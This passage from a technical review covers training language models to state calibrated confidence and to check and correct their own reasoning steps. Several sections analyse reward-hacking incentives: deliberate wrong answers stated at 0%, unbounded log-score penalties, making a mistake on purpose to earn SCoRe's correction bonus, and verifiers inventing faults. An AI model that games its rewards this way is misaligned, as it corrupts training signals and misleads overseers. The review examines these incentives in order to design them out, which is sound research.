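Here e is the hidden state at the last token of a piece, w and b are numbers learned from the labels, and σ turns the result into a probability. The table shows AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The numbers in brackets are calibration error in points.

| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
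| GSM8K | 0.82 (5) | 0.80 (8) | 0.69 (25) | 0.56 (10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (4) | 0.84 (3) | 0.76 (28) | 0.63 (8) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (17) | 0.74 (19) | 0.81 (31) | 0.67 (7) |

The probes worked well on problems like those in their training data. They transferred between GSM8K and MATH, but were badly calibrated on AIME and not much better than chance when trained on maths and tested on logic.

Zhang and colleagues also used a probe to stop R1-Distill-Llama-8B once an answer looked right. With a threshold of 0.9, the model kept its accuracy of 88.6% on MATH and used 19% fewer tokens. They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information efficiently. The saving shows that the model kept checking answers a probe could already identify as probably right.

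#### What a gap between probe and statement would show

If a probe gave the 502 step 30% while the model stated 95%, and the same gap appeared at most of the model's errors, the activations would contain information about correctness that the stated number doesn't reflect. This would support Theron's suggestion that models have an internal signal of uncertainty that is missing from their percentages. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask for stated confidence, so their results cover only probes. Mavi and colleagues measured both for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B, and their scorer trained on activations identified faulty GSM8K solutions much better than stated confidence did.

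The main objection is that a trained probe is an added verifier. It learns from thousands of answers labelled right or wrong, and the model has no such labels when it grades a step. The probe might learn which kinds of problem usually end in a wrong answer, rather than detect particular mistakes. The weak transfer from maths to logic would fit that explanation. A simple probe can only use information that is already in the activations, but its success doesn't show that the model can use that information.

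A fair comparison would also use the same labels to rescale the stated confidence. Any remaining difference in AUROC would be better evidence of unused information.

Another control would be to train a probe on a different model's activations as that model reads the same trace. If this probe did as well as one trained on the original model's activations, the information would be available to any capable reader of the text, as Podolak and Verma's experiment suggests. If it did worse, the original model's activations would contain information missing from the trace. Researchers could then shift those activations along the direction the probe uses and see whether the stated confidence changes, much as Kumaran and colleagues did with decisions to abstain.

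## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Training can change the confidence a model states, but only if the reward depends on the number it writes. The usual reward in reinforcement learning for maths is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected reward is q whether the model writes "30%" or "99%" after it. This reward also favours guessing, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0.

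In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 37 points, the same figures it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

### Rewards that depend on the stated number

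A Brier-type reward is −(p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. If the step is right with probability q, the expected reward is:

$$E[-(p-y)^2] = -q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2 = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on p, and the term before it is highest, at zero, when p = q. The model therefore gets its highest expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The table shows an example for a step with a 70% chance of being right.

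| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.0900 | −0.4900 | −0.2100 |
| 95% | −0.0025 | −0.9025 | −0.2725 |

Writing 95% earns slightly more in seven cases out of ten and much less in the other three.

On its own, this reward would also pay a model to be wrong on purpose. A model that states the true probability earns −q(1 − q) on average, which is −0.21 at q = 0.7 but 0 at q = 0. It could earn the maximum by giving an absurd answer and writing "0%". Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, removes this incentive by adding the ordinary reward for a right answer:

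$$E[y-(p-y)^2] = q^2-(p-q)^2$$

When the model's stated confidence p equals its true probability q of being correct, its expected reward is q², which rises with q. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct, stated with 70% confidence, earns 0.49 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns 0. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

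Under some proper scoring rules, a model can score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer, even with an added reward for right answers. The logarithmic score is ln p for a right answer and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence, so its penalty has no limit. If a right answer also adds 1, a model that states 50% confidence and is right half the time averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. With these weights, a deliberate error scores higher on average whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that rules with a bounded penalty avoid the problem.

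*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward but trains confidence separately from the answer. The model sees a question and the answer it has already given, and learns only to state its confidence in that answer as a number. It can't increase its reward by changing the answer, and the training doesn't aim to improve accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that this method clips the logarithm, which limits the penalty. The 2026 paper also reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets when training combines rewards for correctness and calibration.

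*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives RLCR's formula from a different starting point. Suppose a user wants an answer only if its probability q of being right is at least t. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 2t − 1 for declining to answer, so answering has the higher expected reward only when q is greater than t. If the model states confidence p and a program shows the answer whenever p ≥ t and declines otherwise, the average reward over all values of t from 0 to 1 is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. Both cases match RLCR's formula, y − (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

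Wu and colleagues first put a threshold t in the prompt and let Qwen3-4B-Instruct decide whether to answer. The model declined about as often whatever the value of t, and too often even at t = 0. Training it to state its confidence as a number, then comparing that number with t, worked much better.

### Results for whole answers

In the RLCR experiments, Qwen2.5-7B wrote its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence score. Damani and colleagues trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Both training and testing used labels for final answers only. The table also gives averages over six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

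| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 0.54 | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separately trained classifier | 63.0% | 7 points | 0.66 | 24 points | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 | 21 points | 0.68 |

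RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Its effect on discrimination was smaller. When the model was trained only for correctness, the average token probability of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, but a calibration error of 36 points. In a separate run on maths problems, the calibration error was 10 points with RLCR and 26 with the ordinary reward.

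The same reward also worked on factual questions in Guo, Gu and colleagues' *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026). Training reduced calibration error from 38.3 to 4.9 points, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence before its reasoning and again after its answer, with a separate target for each number. Suppose a model attempts the problem about Grace and Alex ten times and succeeds six times. The first number's target is 60% in all ten attempts, because the model has only the problem at that point. The second number's target is 100% in the six right attempts and 0% in the four wrong ones. The training reward is the reward for a right answer plus a squared-error term for each number.

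The table compares the confidence numbers that two models wrote after their answers to 1,000 maths problems. The models use Cohere's Command R7B and North Mini Code architectures.

| Training | Calibration error, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Calibration error, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | 21.1 points | 0.50 | 16.2 points | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 9.2 points | 0.75 | 2.9 points | 0.81 |
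| *CALIBER* | 2.8 points | 0.81 | 2.2 points | 0.80 |

The advantage over RLCR is clear only for the smaller model. The researchers also used these 1,000 problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, so all the figures probably overstate the models' performance somewhat.

To test whether the match between number and target matters, they swapped the two targets. On maths, this made the 7B model better calibrated by 2.4 points and the 30B model worse by 8.7 points. On three sets of new questions, it made both models worse calibrated. With matched targets, the 7B model's confidence on new questions rose by an average of 5.0 points as it reasoned when the answer was right, and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. All these labels were for final answers.

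### What changes for steps

A Brier-type reward for each step requires a label for each step, which is expensive to obtain. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* describes a method that gets these labels from a judge. The model writes a confidence for every sentence, and a logarithmic reward scores that confidence against the judge's decision on whether the sentence is factually correct.

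Labeling every step by whether the final answer is correct takes less work, but the model would then learn to state its chance of eventual success, not the chance that the step is correct. If a model solves the Grace problem 60% of the time, its expected reward is highest when it states 60% confidence after `grace_weight = 125`, although that line is certainly correct.

Wu and colleagues observed this difference in a critic, a network that some reinforcement learning methods train alongside the model to predict its reward. The critic's prediction at the end of a solution was well calibrated for the final answer. Partway through a solution, the prediction fell when the model reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier step that had caused it.

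Training must also reward the specific confidence grades that were accurate. Several of these studies use GRPO, a method that samples a group of solutions to the same problem and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Basic GRPO treats all the tokens in a solution alike, so if a solution earns an above-average reward, an unjustified "99%" on its fourth line also becomes more likely.

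In a second experiment, Guo, Gu and colleagues trained a model to write a marker for uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If q is the chance of a right answer, using the marker raises the expected score when 3.5q is greater than 5q − 2(1 − q), which means when q is below about 57%. On six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. But the reward is the same wherever the marker appears, so it doesn't directly train the model to put the marker at the faulty step.

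Separate rewards for each step don't ensure that the step confidences agree with the model's confidence in the whole solution. They can also encourage the model to pad its solutions. If training applied RLCR's reward to every step and summed the results, the model would earn another full point for each correct but unnecessary line, such as `people = 2`, that it graded at 100%.

### Step confidence trained on final answers

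Wu and colleagues avoid step labels by combining the step confidences into one number, either their product or their minimum, and comparing that number with the final answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct first reasons privately, then writes out a solution in steps, each with a confidence and a short explanation of that confidence. The combined number goes into the same reward as before.

Multiplying the step grades together can hide inaccurate ones. If a wrong ten-step solution has 80% on every step, the product is 11%, which earns nearly the full reward for a wrong answer even though no step is graded as likely wrong. If the minimum is used instead, at least one step must be graded 11% to earn the same reward, but it doesn't matter which one. For the faulty program, 5% on the first line would earn exactly as much as 5% on the fourth. The model can learn to put the low grade on the right step only indirectly,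 from patterns across many problems.

Unlike the answer-level studies, this one tested the written confidences against step labels. GPT-5 made the labels by judging each step of the solutions to 100 very hard maths problems, with access to the correct final answers. The last column of the table shows the Brier score (lower is better) of a grader whose confidence for every step equals the share of correct steps.

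| Model | Correct steps | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 55.8% | 0.617 | 45.6 points | 0.419 | 0.247 |
| Trained with the product | 49.7% | 0.741 | 31.1 points | 0.305 | 0.250 |
| Trained with the minimum | 53.7% | 0.788 | 25.8 points | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 0.601 | 21.0 points | 0.211 | 0.177 |
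| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 89.1% | 0.719 | 13.0 points | 0.104 | 0.097 |

Training with the minimum greatly improved Qwen's step grades, but their Brier score was still no better than that of a constant confidence. On whole answers, the same trained model scored 0.194, better than the constant's 0.237. Training on final answers therefore made the model's confidence in its answers informative. Its confidence in steps ranks them fairly well but is still far too high or too low.

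Even the AUROC of 0.788 may overstate how well the model locates errors. It compares steps from different problems, and Wu and colleagues note that wrong solutions often contain several errors. A model could therefore score well by giving low grades to every step of a solution that seems wrong overall. The model also divides its own solution into steps, and in one published example the first "step" contains almost the entire derivation.

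### Margins between better and worse prefixes

*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2026) presents RLCM, a method that uses reasoning prefixes instead of steps. A program cuts a trace at set token counts and makes the model answer immediately several times at each cut. The share of correct answers measures how promising the prefix is. The confidence C comes from a probe on the model's hidden states, not from anything the model writes.

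The reward compares the prefixes with a success rate of at least 50% (B⁺) with those below 50% (B⁻):

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{|B^+|}\sum_{b \in B^+} C_b - \frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{b \in B^-} C_b\right)$$

R_answer is 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and λ is a small weight. If the probe gives two good prefixes 90% and 80% and two poor ones 70% and 40%, the margin between the averages is 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30. Lowering all four values by 20 points would leave the margin unchanged, so this part of the reward trains ranking more than calibration. The probe learns the overall level of its values separately, from the measured success rates.

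To find out what contributed to the result, Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained four versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, all with a probe. The table gives calibration error in points.

| Reward for confidence | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, final answer only | 22.4 | 31.7 | 20.0 |
| Margin, final answer only | 12.2 | 20.1 | 12.6 |
| Brier, prefixes | 6.4 | 17.1 | 10.0 |
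| Margin, prefixes (RLCM) | 6.1 | 12.3 | 6.8 |

Rewarding confidence at intermediate points in the reasoning helped with both kinds of reward, and the margin added less when those points were included. RLCM's accuracy over five maths benchmarks was 61.8%, nearly the same as the 62.1% from training for right answers alone. Its average calibration error was 9.1 points, compared with 18.9 for RLCR. But RLCR's confidence was written and RLCM's came from a probe, so the difference in calibration may reflect the reward, the way confidence was read, or both.

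None of these tests used step labels. The targets measure whether the model is right when forced to answer after a prefix, so a low value could mean that the prefix contains an error or that the model hasn't finished its work.

### Collapse onto a few values

GRPO learns only from differences in reward among attempts at the same problem. Suppose all ten attempts at a problem begin with "80%" and six succeed. Each attempt then gets the same reward for its first number, −(0.8 − 0.6)² = −0.04, so GRPO can't use that reward to reinforce one attempt over another. In early *CALIBER* runs, the numbers written before the reasoning collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. *CALIBER* fixed this by training only the first number for the first 400 steps with the 7B model and the first 100 with the 30B model.

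A low calibration error can hide such a collapse. In the same study, a simpler method trained the 30B model to write a single number before its reasoning. The method's calibration error on maths was 2.3 points, almost as low as *CALIBER*'s, but its AUROC was 0.51, about chance level.

### New kinds of problem

Trained confidence is much less reliable on questions unlike those in training. The table below gives calibration error in points. SimpleQA is a set of obscure factual questions, and each model answered only about 5% or 6% of them correctly.

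| Training | Problems like those in training | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5-7B | 3 (HotpotQA) | 21 (average of six sets) |
| *CALIBER*, 7B | 2.8 (maths) | 8.2 (TriviaQA), 29.6 (SimpleQA) |
| *CALIBER*, 30B | 2.2 (maths) | 11.1 (TriviaQA), 39.9 (SimpleQA) |
| Wu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, whole answers | 3.2 (AIME 2024) | 45.9 (SimpleQA) |

These models were still better calibrated than versions without the confidence reward. In Wu and colleagues' test, for example, the error on SimpleQA was 82.1 points before training. Ranking transferred better than calibration, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.70. But a confidence threshold set on maths problems would let through far too many wrong answers to factual questions.

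### Training on the model's own confidence

A proper scoring rule compares confidence with the truth, so training with one requires labels. CORE-PO, a method from Jang and colleagues, instead trains models without labels to prefer solutions that the models themselves graded highly. The grades are token probabilities, P(True), for both the reasoning and the answer.

Accuracy rose on every benchmark tested. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 30.6% to 37.5% on GPQA and from 45.4% to 49.6% on the hardest MATH problems. Training Qwen to prefer answers that won a majority vote gave 34.3% on GPQA and 49.6% on the MATH problems, so grading the reasoning had a clear advantage over majority voting only on GPQA.

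The objection is that this training cannot correct a confident mistake. If the model gives 95% to solutions that add the 2 to Alex's weight and 90% to solutions that subtract it, CORE-PO makes the wrong reading more likely. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their results show a related effect on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average confidence in its reasoning rose from 84% to 95%, while the share of its reasoning that o4-mini judged correct rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%. The gap between the two grew from about 5 to 13.5 points.

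Self-graded confidence looks safer as an addition to real labels. When Jang and colleagues rewarded Llama only for right answers on ARC-Challenge, 73.6% of its reasoning was correct. Adding the model's confidence in its reasoning to the reward raised this to 81.9%, because the model learned to avoid solutions that reached the right option by making false statements about the others.

Labels can also cause overconfidence if the model trains only on its successes. *EpiCaR* compares such training with a version that adds yes/no questions about the model's right and wrong attempts. Qwen3-4B's calibration error on MATH rose from 9.3 to 27.3 points with successes alone, but only to 13.7 with the questions added. Qwen3-8B's error fell from 19.6 to 17.9 points with successes alone, and to 13.1 with the questions. The questions did not always help, as Qwen3-1.7B's error still rose from 10.1 to 29.7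 points. Confidence here was again P(True) for the final answer, so these results don't show how the same training would affect confidence in individual steps.

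## Training models to verify and correct their own steps

A calibration reward changes the confidence a model states in its work, but it doesn't require the model to fix anything. Other training methods reward the correction itself, or the check that leads to it. Asking a model to review its answers is often not enough. When Huang and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell for every model they tested.

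Most of these methods grade whole attempts at a problem rather than single steps. All of them use outside information during training, such as reference answers, human grades or text from a stronger model, though the trained model may work without it at test time.

### Measuring gains from correction

Training can raise the accuracy of a second attempt without teaching a model to correct anything. The table shows invented results for one model before training and three versions of it after different kinds of training. Each attempts 100 problems twice.

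| | Before training | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 38 | 50 | 58 | 48 |
| Wrong, then right | 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Right, then wrong | 12 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong both times | 46 | 50 | 42 | 40 |
| **First attempts right** | 50 | 50 | 58 | 50 |
| **Second attempts right** | 42 | 50 | 58 | 58 |

Version A has only learned not to change its answers. Version B solves more problems on the first attempt and never revises. Version C corrects a fifth of its wrong answers and changes few right answers to wrong ones. Final accuracy alone can't distinguish B from C. Measuring the change in accuracy between attempts separates them, but that change also improves by eight points for A, even though A corrects no wrong answers. A study therefore needs to report first-attempt accuracy, wrong answers corrected and right answers made wrong separately.

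### Why imitating corrections tends to fail

The simplest approach is to train a model to imitate examples in which a wrong solution is followed by a right one. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash with problems from MATH. They had the model attempt each problem twice and built training examples in two ways. STaR kept the cases in which the model had turned a wrong solution into a right one. Pair-SFT joined wrong solutions to right ones from the same attempts. They also tried adding examples in which both solutions were right, to discourage needless changes.

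The table gives percentages of the 500 test problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Second attempt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 41.2% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 54.0% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 54.2% |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% |

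Imitation mainly changed how often the model turned right answers into wrong ones. It never raised the share of repaired problems by more than 0.8 points, and in the last row the model behaved like version A.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to write a good first solution and then copy it with few or no changes. The other is that the errors in the training examples differ from those the model makes after training. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model corrected more errors in a fixed set of the original model's solutions, but fewer in its own new solutions. Similarly, a model that practises on solutions that wrongly add the 2 to Alex's weight may stop making that mistake and get no practice on the ones it still makes.

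The same contrast appeared in programming. After Pair-SFT, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%. But when the trained model revised its own programs on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

#### Imitation that reduced the blind spot

Imitation did help when Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 traces from reasoning models. The fine-tuning reduced the blind spot, the gap between how often the model corrects errors in a user's message and how often it corrects errors in its own turn, by 76.0%. When the planted error in the GSM8K solutions was in the model's own turn, its share of right answers rose from 1.9% to 36.3%.

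Part of the reduction in the blind spot came from worse performance when the error was in the user's message. The share of right answers in that case fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, and the blind spot is measured relative to that share. If it had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot on these problems would have ended at 44% instead of 35%.

More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of reconsidering rather than new mathematical knowledge. The outside help came from the reasoning models that wrote the traces. The score counted correct final answers, and the model had not made the errors itself. The result therefore doesn't contradict the failures of STaR and Pair-SFT, which occurred when a model had to find its own errors.

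### SCoRe: rewarding a better second attempt

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch because the model practises on its current errors, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded right answers in an ordinary two-attempt setup, both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon rarely changed its answer. On the training problems, repeating a right first answer earns the same reward as correcting a wrong one.

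Their method, SCoRe, makes copying less attractive in two stages:

1. The first stage rewards only the second attempt. A strong penalty keeps the model's first attempts close to those of the original model, so it can earn more only by improving the second.
2. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward, leaving out a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, is:

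$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

If α is 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one gets a reward of 3, two right answers get 2, two wrong ones get 0, and a right answer followed by a wrong one gets −1. The total reward is therefore higher for making a deliberate mistake and correcting it than for being right twice. The penalty for moving away from the reference model discourages this strategy, and the MATH results show no sign of it. First attempts were right on 60.0% of problems with or without the bonus.

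| Training of Gemini 1.5 Flash | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 points |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 points |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 points |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 points |
| Reward for single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 points |

SCoRe raised second-attempt accuracy by 23.0 points over the untrained model. Of these points, 14.4 came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, 7.4 from better first attempts, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers, as the share of all problems corrected rose from 4.6% to 5.8%. But the trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct, and it corrected 14.5% of them, compared with just under 10% before training. Its net gain between the first and second attempts is also unlikely to be chance, since it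 corrected its answers to 29 of the 500 problems and changed only seven correct answers to wrong ones.

Extra corrections mattered more in programming. After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on HumanEval rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. Its second attempt corrected a wrong answer on 15.2% of the problems and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 3.0%, compared with 7.9% and 4.9% before training.

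Some repairs could just be lucky second tries. A comparison that limited both methods to 32 solutions per problem, counting revisions, partly addresses this. A majority vote among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while sampling 16 solutions and having the model revise each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. On its first attempt, it multiplied the numbers to get 192 and gave the remainder as 1. On its second, it replaced 8 with 1, which has the same remainder when divided by 7, and got the right answer, 3. SCoRe grades whole attempts, so the model did not have to say which step was wrong. Rewards came from an answer checker for mathematics and from test cases for code. At test time, the prompt says only that there might be an error.

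### S2R: solving, checking and trying again

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write out the check of its solution, which SCoRe leaves implicit. After solving the problem, the model writes a check that ends in a verdict. It tries again if the verdict is "incorrect" and stops if it is "correct".

Training starts with 3,100 to 4,600 examples per model. Each example contains one to four attempts at a problem, with more wrong attempts for harder problems. The model itself produced the wrong attempts, and GPT-4 wrote the checks on the attempts. The researchers discarded any check whose verdict disagreed with the reference answer. The model is trained to write the checks and the final correct attempt, but not the wrong attempts before it.

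Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check answers without solving the problem again, for example by working backwards. They chose this approach because it caught more wrong answers in a comparison on 500 MATH problems before reinforcement learning. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, checks that solved the problem again accepted 87% of right first answers but caught only 67% of wrong ones. Checks that did not solve it again accepted 77% and caught 78%. Ma and colleagues suggest that solving again is more influenced by the solution already written.

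#### Outcome-level and process-level rewards

Reinforcement learning then improves the sequence with one of two rewards. Suppose a model answers 627 to the problem about Grace and Alex, rejects this answer, then answers 623 and accepts it.

| Action | Outcome-level reward | Process-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 627 | +1 | −1 |
| Judge 627 incorrect | +1 | +1 |
| Answer 623 | +1 | +1 |
| Judge 623 correct | +1 | +1 |

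The outcome-level reward depends only on the last answer and applies to the whole sequence, including the wrong attempt. The process-level reward is assigned separately to each attempt and each verdict. Both rewards use reference answers. "Process" usually refers to single reasoning steps, but here it refers to whole attempts and checks, so neither reward would show which line adds the 2.

The table gives average accuracy over seven sets of maths problems.

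| Model | Original | After the examples | Then process-level reward | Then outcome-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 36.7% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3% | 42.4% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

Self-correction probably accounts for little of the large gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version scored 59.9% without S2R, so a fairer estimate of the benefit is about two or three points.

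Two measures show more directly whether the model corrects itself. Error recall is the share of wrong attempts that it judges incorrect. The right-to-wrong rate is the share of problems with a right first answer that end in a wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, the checks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B caught 68% of wrong first answers on the MATH problems and accepted 83% of right ones. At those rates, if 80 of 100 first answers are right, the checks flag about 14 wrong answers and 14 right ones, so half the flags are false alarms.

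Both rewards made this model's checks more accurate overall, with a larger gain from the process-level reward. The outcome-level reward consistently raised error recall. After either kind of training, the model also corrected more wrong answers and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones.

The reward structure can explain the difference. Under the outcome-level reward, a model that accepts a wrong answer ends the attempt and forfeits the reward, while a model that rejects a correct answer loses no reward if its next answer is also correct. The process-level reward penalises both mistakes equally.

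### Training only on checking

Training a model to solve problems doesn't reliably make it better at checking solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify*, Chen and colleagues also tested whether learning to check improves solving, by training Qwen2.5 models only to judge their own answers. At each training step, the model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program labels them by comparing their final answers with the reference answer. The model then sees a problem with one of its solutions and is rewarded only for correctly judging whether that solution is right.

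Models trained this way solved problems about as well as models trained on solving them. The table gives averages over six sets of maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to check | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
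| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Some differences don't show in the averages. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on MATH when trained to check than when trained to solve (74.7% against 70.9%), but lower on the AIME 2025 competition (11.7% against 18.1%). For the smallest model, the results of training on solving were also easy to match, because that training added little. With a majority vote, that model solved 52.2% of the MATH problems before training, 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on checking.

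The models trained to check became better at checking. On solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the smallest model's checking accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3%. Its verdicts also became useful for choosing among its own solutions. Adding these verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy on MATH from 55.2% to 56.4%, and on olympiad problems from 25.8% to 27.2%. Before training, adding its verdicts made almost no difference on these two sets and lowered accuracy on a third.

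Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could correct errors partway through a solution. They had GPT-4.1 cut short Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning on 1,545 problems and insert mistakes, then let models continue from there. The model trained to check answers reached the right answer most often, while training on solving problems helped only slightly. This suggests that training models to judge whole answers can also help them correct errors within a solution. However, these errors were planted, and models handle planted errors much more easily than their own.

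### DeepSeekMath-V2: grading one's own proof

Methods that compare final answers can't teach a model to write proofs, because a proof may have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, replace the answer checker with a trained verifier. The model is far larger than those used for S2R and *Learning to Self-Verify*, and its training has three parts:

1. A verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. A complete proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earns more the closer its score is to theirs.
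2. A meta-verifier checks the verifier's analysis. Without it, a verifier could earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the faults. Mathematicians also graded a sample of these analyses to train the meta-verifier.
3. A proof writer produces a proof, then an analysis and a score for its own work.

Adding the meta-verifier's grade to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the analyses got better.

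The third part addresses a problem that Shao and colleagues observed in the writer. When it wrote and graded a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the writer's own score and m the grade for the writer's analysis, the writer's reward is:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

The table shows the reward when the analysis gets full marks (m = 1).

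| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The earlier attempt to prove that n² + n is even covers only even values of n. If the verifier scores it 0, a writer that also scores it 0 and points out the missing case earns 0.24, while a writer that claims the proof is complete earns nothing. A writer earns the most by adding the missing case before finishing.

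The writer's score is not a calibrated probability, because its reward depends on the absolute difference between that score, s′, and the score the proof receives, s. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. The expected value of 1 − |s′ − s| is 0.6 if the writer gives the proof a 1, 0.5 if it gives 0.5, and 0.4 if it gives 0. The reward therefore favours a score of 1 even though the proof has a 40% chance of failing.

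This method comes closer than SCoRe or S2R to grading individual steps. The writer is prompted to go through the key or doubtful steps and say whether each is correct, and the meta-verifier penalises invented faults. But the whole proof gets one score and the whole analysis gets one grade, so no step earns a separate reward.

#### Results on contest problems

In one test, the trained writer revised its proofs of 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) until it gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts. Average quality rose as the limit on attempts increased, and the proofs it scored highest were better than average. But the trained verifier judged the quality, and the writer was trained to score well with that same verifier, so this test can't reveal faults that both miss.

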